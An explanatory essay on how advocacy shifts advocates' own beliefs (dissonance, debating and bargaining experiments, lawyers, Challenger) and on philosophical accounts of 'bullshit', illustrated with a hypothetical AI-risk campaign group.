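Imagine a campaign group whose staff privately put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity somewhere between one and ten per cent. They show some readers an advertisement that says "Some researchers think AI could be very dangerous" and others one that says "AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone". The second brings in twice as many sign-ups, so they use it. The staff have not deceived themselves yet, because they know that the test showed what makes readers sign up, and that the advertisement they chose gives only the top of their range.

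The press officer then has to defend the sentence in interviews. As her job requires, she collects the best reasons for ten per cent, and nobody asks her to collect the reasons for one per cent. Supporters tell her she spoke well. A new colleague joins because of the advertisement and never sees the original range. Two years later the group plans its work as though one in ten were its own best estimate. A technology company that calms customers by saying "our safeguards are robust" could similarly come to believe that the safeguards need no more testing.

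The story is invented, and the evidence for some of its steps is much better than for others.

### Lying for a dollar

In the 1950s the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had people argue for views they disagreed with. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) summarise the results in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. People who improvised a speech moved further towards its position than people who only listened to one, or who read out a prepared text and concentrated on their delivery. Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments. A press officer who answers hostile questions is improvising, so she is probably more at risk of coming to believe her group's message than an actor who records its script.

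Leon Festinger had another explanation, cognitive dissonance. A person who thinks a task is dull and has just told somebody that it was fun has two conflicting thoughts. This is uncomfortable, and one way to ease the discomfort is to decide that the task was fun after all. But if the person had a strong outside reason for saying it was fun, such as a large payment, there is less discomfort.

Festinger and James Carlsmith tested this on male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them one dollar, and others twenty, to tell the next participant that the experiment had been enjoyable. Afterwards an interviewer who seemed unconnected with the experiment asked how interesting the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.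 The average rating was −0.45 among students who hadn't been asked to lie, −0.05 among those who lied for twenty dollars, and +1.35 among those who lied for one dollar. On this evidence, a badly paid volunteer has more reason to talk himself into his message than a lobbyist on a large retainer, who can tell herself that she says it for the money.

Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 students, including three who refused the job and two who told the next participant the truth, which left only 20 in each group. Dropping people who resist tends to leave those whose opinions move most easily. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of dissonance research in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, and they kept such people in their own main analysis. Their 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 participants for a later version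 of the experiment that varied how free people felt to refuse instead of how much they earned.

Students wrote arguments for a policy they disliked, in most places higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminded some of them that they could refuse, and simply told others to start. A third group wrote about something else. According to the textbook account of dissonance, the students who felt free to refuse should have changed their minds most, because they couldn't blame an order for what they wrote. On a nine-point scale of support for the policy, they averaged 2.60 afterwards, against 2.66 for those told to start and 2.14 for those who wrote about something else. Writing the arguments therefore raised support by about half a point, or a quarter of a standard deviation, whether or not students felt free to refuse. The writers still opposed the policy on the whole.

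The students who wrote against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others. But among those who had been free to refuse, the more conflicted ones ended up less favourable to the policy, the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort drove the change. Vaidis and colleagues think their results could still be explained by a broader form of dissonance, or by Janis and King's idea that people persuade themselves by producing arguments. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers et al. add that many older dissonance studies were too small to be reliable. The press officer can therefore expect making the case to shift their own views toward it somewhat, but the evidence that low pay increases this shift is weak.

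### Reading the evidence with a side to defend

In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer asked what happens when people know which side they are on before they look at the evidence. They gave pairs of people the papers from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair bargained for the motorcyclist and the other for the driver, and delay cost both of them money. Some pairs learned their roles before they read the papers and others afterwards. Each person also privately guessed what a real judge had awarded and was rewarded for accuracy.

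Both groups of pairs read the same pages and had the same incentives when they bargained, but 28 per cent of the pairs who knew their roles while reading failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Having read the pages as advocates, they disagreed more about what the judge would do and what was fair.

Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the effect on people's views of a fair settlement fell from 1.09 standard deviations in the original to 0.65, and the effect on their guesses about the judge fell from 0.93 to 0.39. On average, these effects were about half their original size. The effect on whether pairs settled also shrank, so much that a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) still call the replication successful,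 because the results pointed the same way and people's one-sided weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the failures to settle. The evidence that a role biases how people read is stronger than the evidence that this bias makes negotiations fail.

Timing also matters for people who sell things. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) had people recommend investments to somebody else and offered a commission for recommending a particular one. Advisers who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who had privately made up their minds first. The early group's own beliefs about the investments also shifted. An adviser who simply lied for money could have done so in either order, so the difference suggests that the early group biased their own judgment while forming it.

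Schwardmann and colleagues also cite evidence that financial advisers put their own savings into the poorly performing funds that pay them commission, which they would hardly do if they thought the funds were bad. But optimists may be more likely to become advisers, and purchase records can't separate that from the effect of selling on advisers' beliefs.

### The debating tournaments

Sides must be assigned at random to separate the effect of arguing from people's reasons for choosing a side. Debating tournaments already do this, so Schwardmann and colleagues ran their paid belief measurement there. Their 473 debaters came from 58 countries and were mostly students, with more than two years' experience on average.

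At the start of each round the organisers announced one of 19 motions, for instance that governments should fund geoengineering aggressively rather than try to mitigate climate change. Two teams of two people argued for the motion and two teams against it. The teams had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the topic. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed the debaters at the start of the tournament, after the preparation time, and after the hour-long debate but before the judges announced the ranking.

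In the surveys, debaters gave probabilities for factual statements that would help one side if true. They also estimated the chance that proposition teams would win most of the debates in the other rooms, which measures confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Finally, they divided up to ten euros between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched a side of the motion.

Before the debaters knew their sides, their factual beliefs were the same. After 15 minutes' preparation the two sides had moved apart:

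| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0 to 100) | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the case (0 to 100) | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations (nine steps) | 0.1 of a step | 0.2 of a step |

The 7.2 points is the gap between two groups that had moved in opposite directions, so if each moved about equally, a typical debater shifted by three to four points. The gap in donations was not statistically significant before the debate, but it was afterwards. Fifteen minutes changed what debaters thought was true, but there is little sign that it changed which causes they wanted to help.

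The debate didn't bring the two sides back together. Only the two online tournaments measured confidence afterwards, and the gap there was already 6.9 points before the debate, so part of the apparent rise in confidence isn't real. The fall in the factual gap could have been chance, and the study was too small to rule out modest movement either way. The debaters had listened to each other, since those in the online tournaments could list 2.8 arguments for the opposing side on average before the debate and 3.5 after it. In *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) report that the online debaters' factual beliefs were still 4.1 points apart on the second day, after at least one other debate on a different subject.

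Political disagreement, by contrast, narrowed. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched the proposition's side held factual beliefs 4.6 points more favourable to it than other debaters did. Afterwards the gap was 1.4 points. Many had just argued against their own politics. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to keep defending their positions, which campaigners do daily.

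Higher stakes made no clear difference. At the online tournaments, each question carried a prize of either 5 or 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but that drop was not statistically significant. The more experienced half of the debaters had a smaller factual gap than the less experienced half (4.1 points against 10.0), but the two halves had about the same gap in confidence.

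Debaters whose factual beliefs fit their side scored slightly higher with the judges, but the link was weak (P < 0.10, short of the usual 0.05). It held for beliefs they reported before learning which side they would argue, so self-persuasion can't have produced those beliefs. The result is weak evidence that believing one's case helps, and even weaker evidence that talking oneself into believing it helps.

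### Counting only one's own arguments

Schwardmann and colleagues also asked the debaters how many arguments they had thought of for each side. On average, the debaters had thought of almost one more for their own side than for the other.

This is to be expected of people preparing a speech, and it isn't a fault in itself. Suppose the press officer spends a day on the case for ten per cent and finds eight good arguments, while one or two against it occur to her. The count reflects how she spent the day. To correct for this, she would have to ask how many arguments she would have found in a day spent on the other case. If she notices only that eight is more than two, she will raise her estimate without having learned much about AI.

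The debaters seem to have made this mistake, but it explains only part of the shift. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that one-sided lists of arguments account for 44 per cent of the gap in confidence and only 14 per cent of the gap in factual beliefs. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that nothing else affects both the arguments a debater lists and what she believes. Even so, they suggest that something besides the number of arguments contributed to the shift. Debaters may have judged their own side's arguments more favourably, or wanted their side to be right.

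A campaigner who studies the case for a danger may find sound evidence, and her belief may then be warranted. The debaters' beliefs shifted in opposite directions depending on which side a coin toss assigned them, so the merits can't explain the gap between them. A single campaigner has no counterpart assigned to the other side, so nobody can make the same comparison for her.

### Why the laboratory figures were larger

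Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven laboratory studies that measured the effect of having to persuade or bargain, including the original study by Babcock and her colleagues. The average effect was 0.87 standard deviations in the laboratory studies and 0.18 in theirs, about a fifth as large. Their average includes donations, which barely changed. For factual beliefs alone, their effect was 0.26, nearly a third of the laboratory average.

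Researchers tend to publish large effects and leave small ones unpublished, and they may choose topics on which opinions change easily. The effect varies a good deal by topic. Debaters on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism showed a gap in factual beliefs more than three times the average, while on a few motions the gap was close to zero or in the opposite direction from the one expected. Measuring how far arguing about AI changes people's beliefs would therefore require testing it on that topic.

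### Lawyers

Lawyers resemble professional campaigners more than debaters do, because they work on one side of a case for months. They also learn that representing a client does not mean agreeing with him.

Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin studied students in a moot court, a mock appeal that American law schools use for training. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (2012), they report that the students overwhelmingly came to think the law favoured the side they had been randomly assigned. The more overconfident students also did worse, according to their writing instructors. That conflicts with the debating result. Perhaps judges reward a confident manner in a speech, while a written argument suffers if its author has missed the other side's best points. In *The Role of Need for Cognitive Closure*, Stark and Milyavsky describe earlier research in which lawyers and law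 students tended to be overconfident and to judge fair outcomes in a way that favoured their own side.

*The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (2020), by David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger, reports ten experiments with 3,104 participants. Giving people an incentive to argue for someone changed their beliefs about that person's character and guilt, and about the punishment he deserved. This happened even when participants could earn money for accurate beliefs, and it happened to practising lawyers, whose training is supposed to prevent it. Experience halved the gap in factual beliefs among debaters, but professional detachment does not seem to remove the bias.

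### What fifteen minutes leaves open

None of these experiments measured the effect of years of advocacy, and we cannot simply extrapolate from them. A debater who started at 50 per cent and moved 3.6 points every quarter of an hour would be certain after about three and a half hours. The shift must therefore level off, but nobody has measured where. A campaigner who repeats one claim for ten years might stop drifting after a few points. Her drift might also grow as her friends, income and reputation come to depend on the claim, or reverse as critics find flaws in her argument.

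The figures also can't be applied directly to small probabilities. Most of the debaters' answers averaged between 50 and 60 per cent. If arguing adds a fixed 3.6 points, somebody who starts at 1 per cent would go to 4.6, nearly five times as high. If arguing instead multiplies the odds, a move from 50 to 53.6 per cent raises them by about 16 per cent, and the same person would go from 1 per cent to only about 1.2. Disputes over AI risk are often between 1 per cent and 10, so it matters a great deal which assumption is closer to the truth.

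Campaigners also choose their side. People who join a group that warns about AI usually already thought AI was dangerous, and people who take a job at an AI company usually already thought the work was worth doing. If campaigners put the risk higher than other people do, advocacy may have raised their estimate, or a high estimate, perhaps held for excellent reasons, may have led them to advocacy. Experiments that randomly assign people a side show that arguing can change belief, but they cannot show how much of a particular campaigner's belief came from arguing.

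The press officer also gets praise from allies. The tournaments did not test the effect of praise, since the debaters answered before they heard the results. William Scott tested it in 1957 by having students debate against their own opinions in front of their classes, then announcing winners he had picked in advance. The "winners" moved towards the position they had argued and the "losers" did not. The study was small and comes from a period whose findings have often failed to replicate, so it is only a hint that people move towards believing the strongest version of a claim when supporters applaud it.

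### Blowback

People who persuade themselves may still hear from unconvinced colleagues, but a whole organisation can lose that check. The political scientist Jack Snyder described how this happens in *Myths of Empire* (1991), a study of why powers such as Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second kept expanding until they had united stronger enemies against them.

Snyder's answer begins with domestic politics. The navy, the army, heavy industry and other groups each gained from some part of the expansion, and they supported one another's plans. To justify the result to everyone else, they promoted what Snyder calls strategic myths. They claimed that conquest would bring security, that losing one outpost would lead to losing all the others, and that the enemy was a deadly threat but would back down if confronted. Some of the people who spread these claims may have known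 at first that they were exaggerated. In blowback, the leaders come to believe the claims, or younger officials who grew up hearing nothing else take over.

Leaders can also be trapped by a message they don't believe. A government that has told voters for ten years that retreat would be ruinous will find it hard to retreat, whatever ministers think in private. From outside, this looks the same as blowback, and researchers need diaries, private letters or minutes of meetings to tell the two apart. Likewise, a campaign group that stands by an exaggerated figure may believe it, or may fear how donors would react if the group dropped it.

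Snyder's myths were partly alarming, since they exaggerated foreign threats. The clearest case of an organisation's leaders thinking differently from its specialists involves a reassuring message.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

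*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If the engineers were right, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent. If the managers were right, it was about 0.025 per cent. One accident can't establish the true probability, but it is far less surprising on the engineers' estimate. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired the fleet in 2011.

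Feynman found an argument in a NASA document that, because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The step from "ought to be" to "is" is the same one the press officer takes, except that here the message was false reassurance.

Feynman did not claim to know what the managers believed. He suggested that they might have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep the money coming, or that they might have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they and their engineers were hardly talking to each other. His memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988) offers a theory that combines these explanations. NASA had won support by promising Congress that the shuttle would be cheap and fly often. Engineers who knew better kept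 sending up bad news. Managers who had to keep making the promises found it easier not to hear it, so they discouraged people from telling them and could then speak to Congress with a clear conscience.

That would be a form of blowback in which nobody at the top has to argue himself out of the truth, because it no longer reaches him. But this is a theory about motives from Feynman, who had spent a few months inside the agency. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the records for years, reached a different view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights that came home safely, and they gradually came to treat the damage as normal. If she is right, much of the misplaced confidence came from a run of luck, and NASA could have acquired it without having to persuade Congress of anything.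 The two accounts can both be partly true, since Vaughan best explains how people got used to the damaged seals, and Feynman best explains how a figure as extreme as 1 in 100,000 survived.

### Protecting an organisation that tests its messages

Telling people about the bias is a poor safeguard. Judges at the online tournaments predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly and overestimated the gap in factual beliefs, so people who knew debating well expected the bias, yet the debaters' views still shifted. Babcock and Loewenstein's 1997 review *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* describes a more direct test. Reading about the bias before bargaining over the Texas lawsuit did not make people less biased, because they expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves.

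Making people list the weaknesses of their own case did work. In a version of the experiment where bargainers did this, after being told that failing to think about those weaknesses could cause the bias, 4 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent otherwise. In the campaign group, the press officer would write out the best case for one per cent before preparing to defend ten per cent, and a sceptic would check whether she had made it properly.

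Gneezy and colleagues' advisers also judged better when they made up their minds before they knew which recommendation would pay them. An organisation can copy this by having its researchers write down their estimate, with its range and reasons, before anyone tests a slogan. If they see the sign-up figures first, ten per cent may look better supported to them than it did before. Silvia Saccardo, one of the researchers on the adviser study, has suggested something similar for finance, according to Carnegie Mellon University: firms could delay telling advisers about commissions and leave them less room for flexible judgment. In the experiment, the biased advice disappeared when the researchers removed every possible justification for it, but survived when a slight one remained.

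Campaign groups can't remove every justification for believing their own message, because estimates of extinction risk are almost entirely a matter of judgment. But they can decide in advance what a slogan may claim. If their written estimate is one to ten per cent, a slogan may say "up to one in ten" but not "a one in ten chance", however well the second wording performs.

*Polarized Speech* (Kish 2022) reports that Peter Schwardmann has suggested a different remedy. He thinks people may need a more collaborative way of arriving at the truth, since competitive debate did not bring the two sides together. A group might have its staff work out an estimate jointly with people who disagree, and use its public debates only to persuade audiences.

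Feynman's account suggests that new colleagues may come to believe the message because they have seen only the advertisement. NASA's engineers had a better estimate and would give it to anyone who asked. The easiest of these measures is to give every new member of staff the dated estimate along with the slogan, and to have someone other than the press officer revise the estimate each year. Nobody has tested any of these measures in a campaign group or an AI company, so their value there is a guess.

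## Bullshit: speaking without caring whether it is true

The campaign group's press officer came to believe her slogan. Other people use a slogan for years without asking whether they believe it, because they think only about how well audiences receive it. In *On Bullshit* (2005), first published as an essay in 1986, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of speech bullshit and argued that it is a greater enemy of the truth than lying.

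### What the liar and the bullshitter hide

A liar must think he knows the truth, and he has to make his falsehood fit with the true things his listener might check. Someone who privately puts the risk from AI at one per cent but announces ten has to keep the lower figure in mind and steer his listener away from the colleague who heard him give it. Frankfurt therefore thinks the liar shows the truth a kind of respect even while he works against it.

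The bullshitter has more freedom than the liar. He picks out or makes up whatever suits his purpose, and if anyone questions it, he can make up the context as well. Both pretend to tell us how things are. The liar hides that he wants us to believe something he thinks is false, while the bullshitter hides that he doesn't care whether his statements are true. Those statements may well be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy, so that the only thing wrong with it is how it was made.

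Frankfurt's main example is a Fourth of July orator who speaks bombastically about "our great and blessed country" and its divinely guided founders. The orator wants the audience to think he is a patriot with deep feelings, and isn't trying to change anyone's mind about American history. Another example involves Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had just had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. By her account, Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt finds this reaction absurdly intolerant and allows that it may have been a joke. He uses the story to distinguish people who try to describe something accurately and fail from people who, like Pascal, don't try.

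People who don't care whether what they say is true may still work hard at saying it. Frankfurt's purest cases come from advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research and opinion polls to get the wording exactly right. A campaign group that tests its slogans on readers uses the same methods, but it needn't be bullshitting if it only uses slogans that its own estimate of the risk supports.

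Frankfurt does not count bull sessions, in which friends try out opinions on religion or sex to hear how they sound, as bullshit. Everyone present knows that nobody has to stand by what they say. Two engineers who swap guesses in a pub about the chance of an AI catastrophe are doing nothing wrong by this standard. One of them would be bullshitting if he repeated his guess on television as a considered estimate.

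### Is bullshit worse than lying?

Frankfurt calls bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying because of what it does to the speaker. Truth-tellers and liars both keep track of the facts, so lying doesn't make a person less able to tell the truth later. Someone who regularly says whatever suits him may lose the habit of paying attention to the facts. This is plausible, but Frankfurt offers no evidence for it, and testing it would require a long study of the same speakers.

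But listeners have reasons to judge lying worse than bullshitting. The philosopher Jonathan Webber, whose argument Kotzee summarises, thinks we are right to condemn liars more harshly than bullshitters. If we catch someone lying, we can no longer trust what she says or implies, but if she has only misled us with carefully chosen true statements, we can still rely on the literal meaning of her words.

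Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same contrast. He sets aside indifference and treats bullshitting as insinuating something without saying it outright, as when an advertisement suggests that scientists have approved a diet pill. An accuser can quote a liar's words back at him, but someone who insinuates can reply "I never actually said that", and the accuser then has to prove what the speaker meant to convey. Since offences that are hard to prove usually need stiffer penalties, Reitsma thinks bullshitters deserve more blame in this respect.

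Webber and Reitsma both discuss speakers who mislead by implication, and such speakers often know the truth. So neither argument shows whether indifference is worse than deceit. That probably varies with the speaker. One lie from an engineer about a test she ran could do more harm than an evening of bullshit from someone the audience half ignores.

### Three figures on a desk

Philosophers' definitions of bullshit since Frankfurt differ most over speakers who believe what they say. Suppose a campaigner is writing a talk about AI and has published estimates of one, four and ten per cent for the chance that it will wipe out humanity. She chooses ten because audiences go quiet when they hear it. She also happens to think ten is about right.

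She isn't lying, but she still fits Frankfurt's definition of a bullshitter, whose statement is not "grounded" in a belief that it is true. She believes the figure is true, but that belief played no part in her choice. The definition also requires her to hide this, which she does if she lets the audience assume that she chose the figure because it had the best support.

The choice matters even though she believes the figure. Suppose researchers' honest estimates were spread evenly from zero to ten per cent, with an average of five. A campaigner who always quoted the highest of three such estimates would average 7.5 per cent, while a company spokesman who always quoted the lowest of the same three would average 2.5. Audiences would hear figures that differed by five points on average, although both speakers drew on the same research and researchers had published every figure.

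### Bullshitters who take care to say true things

Some people we would call bullshitters do care whether what they say is true. Thomas Carson imagines an American politician who opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters who support it. An interviewer asks whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who back *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights. She replies that many factors matter, that the Court is a venerable institution and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind. She is bullshitting, even though she takes great care not to be caught in a falsehood. A student who can't answer an exam question and instead writes accurate paragraphs about a related topic is also bullshitting.

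Carson's cases mean that the campaigner may still be bullshitting even if she has checked her facts. If an interviewer asks what she herself thinks the risk is, and she says "Researchers have published estimates as high as ten per cent", her answer is accurate but she has dodged the question.

The linguist Jörg Meibauer says evasion is not bullshit, because evasive speakers do care about the truth. Briciu observes that philosophers can't choose between definitions of bullshit by asking which fits the cases best, since they disagree about the cases. It makes more sense to ask what a definition is for. An audience deciding whether to rely on a speaker's number has reason to worry about both evasive speakers and those indifferent to the truth.

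Another objection is that some bullshitters lie. Frankfurt's essay treats bullshit as something short of lying, but he later accepted that the two overlap. An advertiser who doesn't care what is true about a product may still know something bad about it. If he claims the opposite, he is lying as well as bullshitting.

### Bullshit in the text instead of the speaker

G. A. Cohen thought Frankfurt was wrong to define bullshit by the speaker's attitude instead of by the text. On Cohen's definition, a text is bullshit if it is obscure and nobody can make it clear without turning it into a different claim. As a young Marxist, Cohen had read the followers of the French philosopher Louis Althusser and blamed himself for finding them very hard to understand. When he did extract a reasonable idea from one of their texts, he overestimated its importance, partly because he didn't want to believe he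 had been wasting his time. He later concluded that much of this work was bullshit, although some of the people who wrote it were honest thinkers.

On this definition the campaigner's sentence is clearly not bullshit. "AI has a ten per cent chance of wiping out humanity" may be wrong, but we know roughly what it means, and her reasons for choosing it are irrelevant. "AI will change what it means to be human" is more doubtful. It could mean that people will live differently, which is true but dull, or that we will stop being human, which is startling but unsupported. Cohen had noticed that the Althusserians' sentences often had two such meanings, and seemed both interesting and true as long as nobody separated them.

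Frankfurt's reply to Cohen is the postscript to the essay's anniversary edition, according to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025). Frankfurt complained that Cohen refused to say what counts as clear, and *Prospect* adds that a text can seem absurd at first because it is original. Kotzee objects that nobody can believe a sentence with no content, so nobody can say it honestly, yet Cohen wanted to explain honest people who talk bullshit. Frankfurt was still willing to accept that the word covers both an activity and a product.

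Cova's *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) gives the most developed recent account of bullshit as a product. It begins with a restaurant menu that lists fish and potatoes as "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". Whoever wrote the menu cared about accuracy, since they would not have used that name for venison, but the name is still bullshit. For Cova, a claim is bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked more closely would see that its contribution is much less interesting. The claim might turn out to be meaningless, plainly false, trivial, irrelevant or impossible to support with evidence.

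By Cova's definition, whether the campaigner's figure is bullshit depends on where it came from. If a few minutes' search shows that ten per cent was one blogger's guess, the claim is bullshit, but if the figure comes from serious work, it isn't. It makes no difference whether a careful scientist or a showman repeats it. Under Cova's separate definition of the activity, a person is bullshitting if she cares more about the general impression she makes than about the particular claims she gets people to accept, and knows she has no good reason to think that impression justified. The campaigner would not be bullshitting in this sense if she thought she had good grounds for ten per cent.

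A critic can apply Cova's definition to a claim without knowing what the speaker was thinking. It works less well for disputed forecasts, which a few minutes' checking can't discredit. A sceptic could also argue that no evidence can support any probability of human extinction. In that case an estimate of one in a million would be bullshit just as much as one in ten, and a critic couldn't use the definition against only one side.

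### Indifference to the question being discussed

Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis kept Frankfurt's idea that bullshitters are indifferent, but changed what they are indifferent to. In *Bullshitting, Lying, and Indifference toward Truth* (2017) they treat conversation as a joint inquiry made up of smaller questions, such as when the bus leaves or how cold it is outside. A speaker is bullshitting about a question if she offers an answer without caring whether her evidence suggests it is true or false. This covers Carson's politician, who cares whether each sentence is true but not whether the interviewer's question gets an answer.

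Cova thinks the definition covers too many people. It would make a bullshitter of Bob, who has a medical condition and is so tired of people asking how he feels that he always says "fine" without thinking. Kotzee adds that some conversations have no clear question, and that sometimes the question itself is bullshit. If an interviewer asks whether robots will kill us or keep us as pets, a guest who replies that this is a silly way to think about AI is refusing the question, but she is the only person there trying to advance the inquiry.

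Whether the campaigner is bullshitting depends on what she wants from her audience. If she wants them to accept that the risk is ten per cent, and believes it herself, she is not indifferent in Stokke and Fallis's sense, because she is trying to get a particular answer accepted. If she only wants the room to go quiet, and any sufficiently grim sentence would have done, she is in the same position as the Fourth of July orator.

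Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, return to a case that had been a problem for this account. Louise wants to sell an umbrella to Tom, who is going to Chicago. She tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, though she believes the opposite. By the 2017 definition she is only lying, since she wants Tom to accept a particular false answer about the weather. Yet she also seems to be bullshitting, while Jerry, who gets out of a dinner by making up a meal with his mother, does not.

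To explain the difference, they ask what the speaker would have done with a different belief. A speaker is not guided by the truth if she would make the statement for the same reason whether she believed it or not. Louise would have told Tom about the rain in order to sell the umbrella even if she had thought it true. If Jerry really had been eating with his mother, he would have said so because it was true. The test sorts the standard cases like this:

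| Speaker | Lying? | Bullshitting, on the 2017 definition? | Bullshitting, on the 2025 test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry, who invents a dinner with his mother | Yes | No | No |
| Children who send a stranger the wrong way for fun | Yes | No | No |
| An orator who tells a patriotic story she knows is false | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Louise, who invents the rain to sell an umbrella | Yes | No | Yes |

Stokke and Fallis offer the test as an idea to explore. They admit that one could describe Louise as someone who, if she believed the claim about rain, would mention it because it was true and be glad that it helped her sales. The test still suits speakers who believe what they say, because it depends on whether the belief made any difference, not on whether it exists.

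Whether the campaigner is bullshitting on the 2025 test depends on what she would have done if, the day before her talk, she had read a convincing refutation of the ten per cent estimate. If she would have used it anyway because it has the most effect, she is bullshitting now, even though she believes it. If she would have switched to four per cent, she is not bullshitting, because she chooses for effect only among figures she finds credible. Her choice would still mislead an audience that took ten per cent to be the typical estimate, and on Reitsma's account she would be bullshitting if she meant them to take it that way.

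### Not caring as a settled attitude

These definitions judge particular statements, but the British philosopher Quassim Cassam is interested in the sort of thinker who makes them. In *Vices of the Mind* (2019) he describes "epistemic insouciance", a casual lack of concern about whether one's claims have any basis in reality or are adequately supported by evidence. He counts it as a vice because it gets in the way of knowledge, and regards bullshit as its typical product.

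One choice of figure wouldn't show that the campaigner has this vice. We would need to know how she usually behaves, for example whether she shrugs when a colleague asks where a number came from. Cassam's idea also covers her private thinking, which Frankfurt's mostly doesn't. She could be insouciant about how she came to believe the figure as well as about why she quoted it. Insouciance doesn't require an intention to deceive, so a person can be open about it.

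Indifference to truth can't fully explain bullshit, because people who care about truth also bullshit when their situation rewards it. Cova's example is the academic reference letter. Professors who despise exaggeration still call ordinary students brilliant, because everyone else's letters do and the student would lose a place if theirs were sober. Campaign groups competing for donors' attention and AI companies competing for investors' attention are under similar pressure to sound more certain than their rivals.

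### What psychologists have measured

Frankfurt predicted that bullshit would appear whenever people have to talk about something they don't know enough about. John Petrocelli tested this in *Antecedents of Bullshitting* (2018). In his first experiment, nearly 600 people read about Jim, who had pulled out of a local election, and listed their thoughts on why. Petrocelli varied how much they knew about Jim, whether he told them they had to give an opinion, and whether they expected readers who knew Jim well. Afterwards they rated how concerned they had been with evidence when writing their answers. People bullshitted more when they felt obliged to have an opinion and when they expected to get away with it.

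In the second experiment, more than 200 people gave their views on social issues such as capital punishment. Some of them expected to justify their views to a professor. These people bullshitted less if they thought the professor disagreed with them or if they didn't know the professor's view. If they expected the professor to agree with them, they bullshitted about as much as people who didn't have to explain themselves.

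A campaigner who speaks mostly to supporters, or an executive who speaks mostly to shareholders, is therefore in the situation where Petrocelli found the most bullshit. Hostile interviews should help, but people who improvise a defence of a claim tend to move towards believing it, so a press officer who stopped bullshitting could still end up persuaded by her own arguments.

One weakness of Petrocelli's measure is that it relies on participants to say how much they cared about evidence, and someone who doesn't care about evidence may not judge that carefully. The experiments also dealt with Jim and with familiar political topics. They show which conditions make people less careful, but they don't estimate how much public speech about AI is bullshit.

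Shane Littrell, Evan Risko and Jonathan Fugelsang built a questionnaire to measure how often people bullshit. *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale* (2021), which reports four studies, distinguishes persuasive from evasive bullshitting. Persuasive bullshitters want to impress people or win them over. Evasive bullshitters avoid a frank answer that might hurt somebody or damage their own reputation, as Carson's politician does. People who reported more bullshitting scored lower on honesty and on tests of cognitive ability, and were more likely to claim knowledge they didn't have. The scale measured something distinct from lying, which supports Frankfurt's view that bullshitting and lying are different habits.

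The same researchers then tested the saying that you can't bullshit a bullshitter. In three studies with 826 people (2021), they found the opposite for one of the habits. The more often people bullshitted to impress or persuade, the more easily they fell for impressive-sounding nonsense and other misleading information, even after allowing for differences in cognitive ability and in how analytically people think. By contrast, some research suggests that people who often deceive are better at detecting deception.

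These are correlations, so they don't show that bullshitting makes anyone gullible. Some people may care little about accuracy, and so both talk loosely and accept loose talk, which would fit Cassam's account well. The experiments also use "bullshit" in two senses. Psychologists who measure how often people bullshit mean roughly what Frankfurt meant, but those who measure who falls for it mostly use statements with no adequate meaning, some generated at random by computer programs, which is closer to Cohen's sense. We also don't know how well the results carry over to frightening claims. Cova cites research in which people found cheerful nonsense more profound than gloomy nonsense, so people who are drawn to empty wisdom may not be drawn to alarming nonsense.

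### Bullshit, self-deception and the slide into belief

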